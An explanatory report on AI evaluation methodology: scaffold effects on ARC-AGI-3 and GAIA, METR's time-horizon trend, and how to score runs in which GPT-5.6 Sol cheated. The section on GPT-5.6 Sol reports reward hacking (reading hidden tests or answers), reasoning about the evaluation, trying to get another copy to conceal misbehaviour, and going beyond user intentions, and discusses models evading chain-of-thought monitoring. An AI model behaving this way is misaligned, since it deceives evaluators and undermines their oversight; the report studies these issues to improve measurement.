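Comparability is the better argument for a common scaffold, but a common scaffold can still handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it puts them in unfamiliar conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features of the Claude interface. If it had, conditions were unequal even in the official test.

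OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table put this figure beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra in its own harness with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but not that the other two models had run without those settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledges that TNW had published the mixed comparison without a caveat.

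Astra scores 92 points higher than Sol in the mixed comparison, but 55 points higher when both models use the Standard harness. With the two features on for both models, the nearest available scores are 38.3% for Sol and 99.9% for Astra, a gain of about 62 points, though Sol's score comes from the public games. The improvement is still very large in both fixed-harness comparisons, but at least 30 points smaller than in the mixed one.

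ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was an AGI, and it now publishes scores from both harnesses. But the summary table in its *Results* gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. As of November 2026, the table listed 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, so anyone who uses it to compare the two models makes the same mixed comparison.

### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

METR's and ARC Prize's results differ partly because the two groups varied the scaffold in different ways. All four scaffolds in METR's test let an agent work through a long programming task. ARC Prize's Standard harness withholds most of the model's memory, even though the benchmark requires the model to learn as it goes. A controlled experiment can show how much scaffolds matter in more ordinary cases.

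*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose tasks involve browsing the web and reading files. Each model was to attempt each question three times in each scaffold. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third wrote a complete plan, then executed it from a fresh prompt.

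The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of the two levels tested. It scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This gap excludes runs disrupted by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's service, which affected the second and third scaffolds most. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, which is probably too low because the fault was unrelated to the model's ability. But the fault occurred when an agent tried to fetch a web page, so the excluded runs may have included a disproportionate number of difficult questions, which would make 28 points too high.

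| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold, faults counted as failures | Gap with faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions once the faulty runs were excluded, but on the harder questions Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the scaffold will matter less as models improve.

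The ReAct agent also had different tools. It had a full web browser instead of web search, and it had no text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. For Opus, the other two scaffolds, which had the same tools as each other, improved on ReAct by almost the same amount (1.20 and 1.29 on the study's log-odds scale), so the tools might account for much of the 28 points. Gemini gives a cleaner comparison because it used identical tools in two scaffolds on the harder questions. It scored 75% with the planner, actor and rater and 86% with the plan written in advance.

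Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, to control costs. A scaffold that forces a model to plan may help more under that condition than when the model already reasons at length before acting. On the harder questions, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt and the plan-first scaffold made 6.4, so additional tool calls do not explain the results.

### Scaffolds on a public leaderboard

In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for similar effects in existing data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on several agent benchmarks. The leaderboard usually tests a model both in a general scaffold and in one made for the benchmark.

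In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so this saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. The saving depends on the general scaffold used for comparison, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, and would be smaller with a better one. The specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks.

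They then tested whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores. Cost and the choice of benchmark together accounted for about 52% of it. Adding scaffold identity improved the fit more than adding model identity. This result applies to the leaderboard's mix of entries and does not establish that scaffolds matter more than models in general. A collection with one very poor scaffold and 18 similar models would produce the same result.

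Changing the scaffold can also reorder the models. On GAIA, the rank correlation between two scaffolds, Kendall's τ, was 0.17. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the swaps must be noise, because models with nearly equal scores easily change places on a rerun. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the ranking mostly stayed the same. Starace cites a larger comparison by Ndzomga (2026), with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which absolute scores shifted but the rank order remained stable.

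Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, another benchmark in the data. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train its models in that scaffold. METR's result is compatible with this, because METR used other tasks and compared Claude Code with a different scaffold, but it suggests that any such advantage doesn't carry over to every kind of work.

### Common-scaffold and best-scaffold scores

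Two models, A and B, can be compared in the same scaffold e or each in its own best scaffold:

Common scaffold: S(A, e) against S(B, e)

Best scaffold: max S(A, e) against max S(B, e), each over all the scaffolds tried

Starace's results show that the leading model can change depending on whether models are compared in a common scaffold or each in its best one. On the harder GAIA questions, the reported scores and gaps imply that GPT-5.5 led by 7 points when both models used ReAct, with about 76% to Gemini's 69%. The plan-first scaffold was the best of the three for both models, and there Gemini led by 4 points, with 86% to GPT-5.5's 82%. Neither lead is secure, because there were only 86 questions at that level. Comparing Gemini in its best scaffold with GPT-5.5 in ReAct would give Gemini a 10-point lead, but it wouldn't show which model is better in a common scaffold or which is better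 when each uses its best. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in its table for Astra.

Gundlach and colleagues recommend choosing scaffolds according to the purpose of the evaluation. To predict how models will perform in use, an evaluator should test them all in the same scaffold, the one people will use. To find the most each model can do, the evaluator should try several scaffolds and take the best.

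| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 50.7% and 14.5% of bootstrap samples | How often does a commercial scaffold come out ahead of METR's, for an agent working alone? |
| 62.7%, Standard harness | How does Astra compare with other models that have the same minimal interface? |
| 99.9%, Provider Adapter harness | How well does Astra do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it? |
| 28 points on GAIA | How far did the choice of scaffold and tools move one model's score? |
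| About 100 times cheaper | How much did a specialised scaffold save in the most favourable cases? |
| 58% of pairs | How often did two models keep their order when the scaffold changed on GAIA? |

The other models in OpenAI's table had not had a similar scaffold search, so the 99.9% figure does not give a full best-scaffold comparison either. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when run in a harness built by Nvidia. Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 30 points in the Standard harness, but their scores may hardly differ when each uses its best known scaffold.

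A best-scaffold comparison is therefore fair only if someone has searched about equally hard for a good scaffold for each model. The evaluator also needs to choose the scaffolds on separate tasks, because picking the best of several noisy scores biases the result upward. METR measured Opus 4.5's horizon with ReAct and GPT-5's with Triframe, so comparing the two is closer to a best-scaffold comparison, limited to METR's own scaffolds, than to a test under identical conditions.

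## GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of runs that cheat

The scoring rule is part of the protocol, just as the scaffold is, and it matters most when an agent can pass a task without really doing it. In June 2026 METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. They ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

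### METR's evaluation and its three horizons

On 26 June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI supplied a guide to its Codex scaffold and answered a questionnaire about risk.

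METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it did not change any conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

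METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
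|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It calls measurements above 16 hours with this suite unreliable, and the two larger estimates are far above that. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

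METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, puts the model below the High threshold as well.

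This evidence is weaker than a measured ceiling. The trend suggests that a large jump would be unusual but can't rule one out, and METR's summary omits the benchmark scores. The horizons alone could not have supported the conclusion. METR had treated a horizon of 20 hours as still safe in its argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, but the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol extends to 40 hours even under the strictest scoring.

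### Three assumptions about a missing outcome

When a model cheats on a run, the run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Every way of scoring that run therefore requires an assumption about how an honest attempt would have gone.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 20 are cheats. Let q be the share of those 20 runs that would have succeeded if the agent had worked honestly. Its success rate without cheating would then be

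(50 + 20q) / 100

| Treatment | Success rate | Assumed q | How 20 honest attempts would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50/100 = 50% | 0 | All would have failed |
| Leave out | 50/80 = 62.5% | 0.625 | They would have succeeded as often as the other 80 |
| Count as successes | 70/100 = 70% | 1 | All would have succeeded |

Apart from chance and mistakes in sorting the runs, the rate must lie between 50% and 70%, whatever the value of q. Leaving out the runs that cheat gives 62.5%, which is only a guess at where the rate lies in that range. This figure is too high if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, because few of those runs would have succeeded honestly. If the agent cheats whenever it notices an opportunity, even on easy tasks, 62.5% could be too low.

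The strict score of 50% estimates the agent's rate of genuine success under this protocol, S(m, e), so it is the usual lower bound on capability. The 70% score, which counts cheats as successes, is not an upper bound on capability, because a better scaffold might beat it. Counting cheats also makes the score unreliable as a measure of human working time, because an agent that finds the answer to a 16-hour task through a fault in the test has not done the work that would take a human 16 hours.

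Strict scoring makes models harder to compare, because the scores reflect both ability and the tendency to cheat. If two models could solve the same tasks honestly, the one that cheated more would get the lower score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but GPT-5.6 Sol could still be more capable than Opus 4.6. If each new generation of models cheated more, strict scoring would tend to understate progress, much as a token cap does when it limits newer models most.

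### Why a few long runs can change the horizon so much

In the example, the choice of treatment changes the success rate by at most 20 points, but METR's horizon changed more than 20-fold. If the fitted success curve is nearly flat, a small rise in it greatly increases the task length at which it crosses 50%.

An invented suite with tasks of only two lengths makes the effect easy to calculate. An agent makes 90 runs on one-hour tasks and succeeds honestly in 72 of them, or 80%. It also makes 10 runs on 16-hour tasks, with 4 honest successes, 3 honest failures and 3 cheats. Let L₁ and L₁₆ be the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), at the two lengths. A logistic curve can pass exactly through both points, which gives

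β = (L₁ − L₁₆) / ln 16

h = e^(L₁/β) hours

When runs that cheat count as failures, L₁ is 1.39 and L₁₆ is −0.41, so the slope β is 0.65 and the horizon h is 8.5 hours.

| Treatment of the 3 cheats | Success on 16-hour tasks | Success on all runs | Slope β | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 76% | 0.65 | 8.5 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 78% | 0.40 | 33 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 79% | 0.19 | About 1,250 hours |

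Counting the three disputed runs as successes rather than failures raises the overall success rate by 3 percentage points and multiplies the horizon by nearly 150. If the cheating had instead occurred in three of the 18 unsuccessful runs on one-hour tasks, counting those runs as successes would have raised the horizon only from 8.5 to 9.2 hours.

METR's suite has tasks of many lengths, so its fit is steadier than this one, but the same problem arises near the top of its range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can solve and harder ones it can't. Counting cheating runs as successes removes some of the failures METR needs to set the upper end of that bracket. *How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of ordinary results, that solving a few of the longest tasks through luck or overfitting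 can raise a model's horizon considerably.

Leaving out cheating runs weakens the estimate most where there are few tasks. If the model cheats in all six runs on a task, the task drops out of the data. Losing five of 200 short tasks would hardly matter, but the suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, even after METR (2026) more than doubled their number. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval went from 8 times the lower end to nearly 900 times.

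Intervals for the best models are wide even under METR's standard scoring. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

### When the strictest figure is too high

The 11.3 hours is a central estimate, so it could be too high by chance alone. The lower end of the interval, 5 hours, would be a safer lower bound if METR had found every cheat. But any undetected cheats count as successes, and the interval does not account for them.

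If the reviewers in the 100-run example catch only 80% of cheats, the 20 they found imply 25 in total, and the other five are among the 50 apparent successes. The genuine success rate is then 45%, so the strict score of 50% is not a lower bound. If the reviewers catch two-thirds of cheats, the genuine rate is 40%. Missed cheats inflate a time horizon most when they occur on long tasks. In the two-length suite, a single missed cheat among the four long successes would mean that the true horizon was 5.6 hours instead of 8.5.

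Reading a model's reasoning can help reviewers find cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly overt and considered this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. It credited OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions.

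Some evidence also suggests that the model sometimes hides what it does. METR observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that the strict score has become less reliable. Evaluators could check their detection rate by planting known examples of cheating among the records and counting how many the reviewers find.

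Marking cheats as failures can even raise a horizon. This happens when a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, so the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task length. If the agent in the two-length suite succeeded on 80% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, its horizon would be 50 hours. If some of the short successes were then reclassified as cheats, lowering the short-task rate to 70%, the curve would flatten and the horizon would rise to about 200 hours. This is less likely for the estimate of 11.3 hours, which is within the range of METR's task lengths.

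### Prompts and task wording

METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, in addition to the model's own tendencies. One reason may be that models read instructions too permissively. According to Transformer, OpenAI gave this explanation, along with eagerness to finish the task, for cases where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended. A model that assumes it may do anything not explicitly forbidden should cheat less when the task states the rules.

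IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The security company Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for the same model in its own tests, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models cheated more than half the time in both sets of tests. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety says in the IT Brew article that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. Cheating rates clearly depend on the model, but, like capability scores, they hold only for the protocol that produced them.

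Task design also matters. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or that were easy to cheat on.

Explicitly telling the agent not to cheat can supply some of the missing outcomes, because an agent that obeys will succeed or fail honestly. The evaluator should then repeat all 100 runs, because rerunning only the 20 cheats could push the score too high, just as rerunning only failures does. Older models need the same instruction if their results are to be compared in a trend. The evaluator still has to check the new runs for cheating, because the instruction may make some models hide it instead of stopping.

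### Reporting more than one figure

METR may have scored an earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in two ways. According to an AI-generated news item credited to Smith, the model's horizon was about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure, and its higher score came from gaming the test. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public list of horizons in April 2026.

In early September 2026, that list still had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR publishes a horizon there only when it is confident in the estimate. In June, its standard rule was still to count cheating as failure, and it gave the other two figures because the choice of rule changed the result so much. METR's November update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as Newsroom America reports, so losing a few long tasks should now affect the estimate less.

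Three figures are more informative than one, but readers also need to know how many runs the evaluators disputed and how long those tasks were. METR's summary gives neither, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the jump from 11.3 to 270 hours came from a few tasks.

OpenAI also reports two figures for a different scoring problem in its system card. Longer answers tend to earn more marks on HealthBench, so OpenAI gives each score with and without an adjustment for length. GPT-5 leads GPT-5.1 by 57.7 to 50.9 with the adjustment, but GPT-5.1 leads by 64.2 to 63.1 without it. A reader who saw only one pair of scores would not know that the ranking depends on the adjustment.

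## METR's time-horizon trend and the limits of its task suite

METR estimates how fast AI is improving at software work by fitting a line through the time horizons of the best models. The horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and two independent reanalyses in late 2026 did not overturn that finding. The rate of growth is much less certain. In January 2026, METR's doubling time was 196 days or 89 days, depending on the year the line started. By May the tasks were almost too easy to measure the best model, and in November METR published results from a harder suite.

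### From single runs to a doubling time

METR's trend is based on how long tasks take humans and on the success curve METR fits to each agent's runs. About four people typically attempt a task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in its January suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR gives less weight to similar tasks when it fits the curve. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as three tasks.

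The last step uses only frontier models, those with the longest horizon so far. METR plots their horizons h against their release dates D and fits a line:

log₂ h = a + D/d

Here a is a constant and d is the doubling time. At each step, METR's choices set a condition on the result.

| Step | Result | Condition that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Timing people | A length for each task | Who the people were, and how their failed attempts count |
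| Running agents | Passes and failures | Scaffold, token and time limits, and the rule on cheating |
| Fitting a curve | One horizon per model | The curve's shape, the weights and the success threshold |
| Choosing models | A list of record-holders | Which models METR was able to test |
| Fitting the line | A doubling time | The start date, and the assumption of steady exponential growth |

METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, and uses the dates only to fit the trend line, so its method for estimating horizons does not assume exponential growth. In its original paper, METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse than an exponential. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so no one could tell from the data where it would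 level off.

METR's choice of models can distort the measured rate of improvement. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in early September 2026 the list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If METR skips a record-breaking model and tests a similar one three months later, the improvement appears three months late. Choosing record-holders also favours estimates that came out too high by luck, just as choosing the best of ten scaffolds does. This bias matters more for recent models, whose estimates are the noisiest, so it probably makes the trend look slightly too steep.

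### How the start date changes the rate

METR's January results gave three doubling times for three starting years. A doubling time of d days means growth of 2^(365/d) a year.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 5-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

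If the horizons had grown at a steady rate, the start date would make little difference apart from chance. But a rough calculation from the horizons Lee lists shows that growth sped up. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. That is 3.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every 6.3 months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which adds 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months.

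The faster rate depends heavily on the last model, whose time horizon has a very wide interval. The doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months using the interval's lower end of 5 hours, and 2.1 months using its upper end of 66 hours. A line fitted to many models is steadier than a line between two, but the last few points in a short series still have a lot of influence.

Choosing a start date after seeing the data can also exaggerate a speed-up, because an analyst may pick the point from which growth looks steepest. The 2024 start is less open to this objection. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report in March 2025 already noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. That suggestion was speculative because it was based on only six data points, but the models released afterwards supported it.

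Cotra, who works at METR, based a forecast on the slower trend, in which time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, so continuing the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making her forecasts, she considered them much too conservative.

The recent growth rate may still be temporary. The forum post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. On this view, developers have gained quickly by expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of training, and they cannot keep increasing that share. The prediction relies on an explanation of what caused the growth, which METR's trend line doesn't show.

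The long series also combines two sets of measurements. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the January suite. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed significant changes to the scaffold, so a trend line starting in 2019 must use their older estimates. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, so the change of suite probably doesn't explain most of the speed-up.

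### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from producing extreme values. The correction lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

A small error in the slope can have this effect when a model passes most of the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. On a logistic curve through that point with slope β, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) hours. If the true slope is 0.60, the horizon is 10.1 hours. A penalty that flattens the slope to 0.55 raises the horizon to 12.4 hours, so removing the penalty cuts it by 19%. For a weaker model that succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks, the horizon is one hour with either slope.

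The correction matters less for the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at an 89-day doubling time. Two years at that rate is 8.2 doublings, so taking a third of a doubling off the end lengthens the doubling time only from 89 to about 93 days. The January table therefore makes recent growth look slightly too fast, but the correction is far too small to explain the gap between 89 and 196 days.

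### What "at least 16 hours" means

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the same time, it published its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model solved all five, and they were a random sample of such tasks, METR could be 95% confident only that the model solves at least 55% of tasks of that kind. With one failure, that lower bound would fall to 34%. Shorter tasks help locate the curve relating success rate to task length, but if the model passes nearly all of them, they can't show the length at which its success rate drops below 50%.

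This limit comes from the suite ceiling rather than weak elicitation. More tokens or a better scaffold might turn a few of the remaining failures into successes, but that would leave METR even fewer failures from which to estimate an upper limit, so it needed harder tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated" only weeks after METR expanded it.

"At least 16 hours" also sounds more certain than it is. The lower bound at the usual level of confidence is 8.5 hours, so the true horizon could well be below 16. Sixteen hours is the point where the suite stops giving reliable measurements.

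Entering such a model in the trend as exactly 16 hours can hide a speed-up. Suppose models released four months apart have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the next one has a true horizon of 64 hours. An ordinary fit to the five true values gives a doubling time of 2.9 months. If the suite can only show that the last model reached at least 16 hours, and an analyst enters 16, the doubling time is four months, the same as for the first four models. Leaving the last model out also gives four months, and dropping every model that reaches the ceiling removes the models that improved most.

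A better method treats the value as censored, meaning that the analyst knows only that it lies above a limit. The fit then asks how probable it is, under each possible trend, that the horizon exceeds 16 hours:

P(h ≥ 16) = Φ((log₂ ĥ − log₂ 16)/s)

Here ĥ is the horizon that the trend predicts for the model's release date, s is the usual scatter around the trend, measured in doublings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is one doubling, the probability is 16% for a trend that predicts 8 hours, 84% for one that predicts 32 hours, and 99.9% for one that predicts 128 hours. The observation is therefore evidence against slow trends but hardly distinguishes between fast ones.

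Even this is too confident for Mythos Preview, because METR is not certain that its horizon exceeds 16 hours. The best solution is to fit the trend directly to every model's passes and failures, so that the uncertainty about each horizon carries over into the estimate of the doubling time.

METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours, 140 days before it added Mythos Preview. In a rough check using those dates in place of release dates, a doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of about 8 hours for Mythos Preview, and one of 89 days predicts about 15 hours. Mythos Preview's interval includes the 15-hour prediction and only just excludes the 8-hour one. Since the figure for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, the result is only weak evidence for the faster trend.

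### The November suite

METR responded to the ceiling by adding longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues conclude in the update's title that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Press summaries give a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the January figures of 131 days for a 2023 start and 89 days for a 2024 start. Comparing these figures doesn't show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down, because the start date, the suite and the models may all differ. A fair comparison would fit both sets of results over the same period, ideally with the same models on both suites.

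Adding longer tasks lets the suite measure longer time horizons, but human completion times are harder to establish for those tasks. Paying several people to work for weeks on one task costs far more than paying them for an afternoon, and more of them will give up. The lengths assigned to the new tasks are therefore likely to depend more on estimates.

The open-ended tasks measure something that time horizons don't. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluations that models designed were still not useful to METR's staff, but METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

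Two verbal grades can show that models improved, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. The exponential trend describes work that a program can check. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress on such work, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

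### A curve in place of a straight line

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and log human time with a flexible curve, using results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Their simpler model is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

where t is the human time, α is the ability of the AI, and β is the same for every AI. METR's approach amounts to setting f(x) = x. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve that can bend wherever the data require it but can never fall. They also built a second model in which each task has its own difficulty and repeated runs by the same AI tend to agree.

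To compare the models, they fitted each one to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. Both new models predicted more accurately than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because of the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the two new models give nearly the same success curves.

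The spline therefore changes the middle of METR's chart more than its recent end. The speed-up since 2024 is unlikely to be just an effect of models crossing the flat region, where horizons jump without much gain in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the estimated abilities α instead of horizons, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, the two series almost coincided (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match).

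METR's straight-line horizons thus seem to track ability on these tasks very closely, even where they are poor estimates of task length. Any change in the trend's slope around 2024 would also appear in the abilities. The speed-up could still be partly noise, but the flat region does not explain it.

The reanalysis is more worrying for the future of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the roughly straight relationship between difficulty and human time, seen for tasks of up to about a day, need not continue for longer ones. If difficulty hardly rises between tasks of one day and one week, a small gain in ability could lengthen the horizon several-fold, but if it rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with every set of horizons, because a straight-line fit would not reveal either problem.

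### Errors in the human times

Most analyses treat the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) carries this uncertainty through to the estimates of the horizons and the doubling time. Its pseudonymous author wrote the analysis code almost entirely with AI and published it.

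| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Take account of failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Shift human times by as much as people typically differ | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tried | The doubling time changes by less than 10% |

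Failed attempts matter because the people who finish a task tend to be the fast ones. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and two others give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. If the other two would have needed at least 8 hours each, the mean for all four is at least 4.8 hours. A longer task time means a longer horizon for any AI that can do the task.

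As with AISI's cyber tasks, a uniform error in the human times would change the horizon but not the doubling time. For example, a 2.3-fold error could turn a 12-hour horizon into 5 or 28 hours.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that would change the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical worker. If this error grows steadily from nothing on one-minute tasks to a factor of two on 16-hour tasks, correcting it would increase the number of doublings between those lengths from 9.9 to 10.9. The trend would then be 10% steeper, and a doubling time of 89 days would become 81.

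The measured trend could also be faster than the true one. METR says that the people who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who attempted the machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. If the longest tasks are mainly machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, their human times could be too long compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check who attempted which tasks.

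### Horizons on real research work

A robust doubling time on METR's tasks does not establish how long a task AI can complete in a real workplace. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the length is a matter of minutes. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, using figures the companies published about their own staff's use of AI. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

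Those multiples compare real work with a horizon that Naam estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, rather than one that METR measured. Naam converts the index to an 80% horizon using the rule that about five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The multiple of 33 implies a horizon of nearly 9 hours. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 4 hours, for Mythos Preview, and the OpenAI figure is one-fifteenth of that. Some extrapolation is reasonable because OpenAI's staff were using newer models by October, but it accounts for about half of the gap.

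Differences in context could explain much of the rest of the gap, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how fast its own researchers work, a large gap would appear even if the AI performed equally well in both settings.

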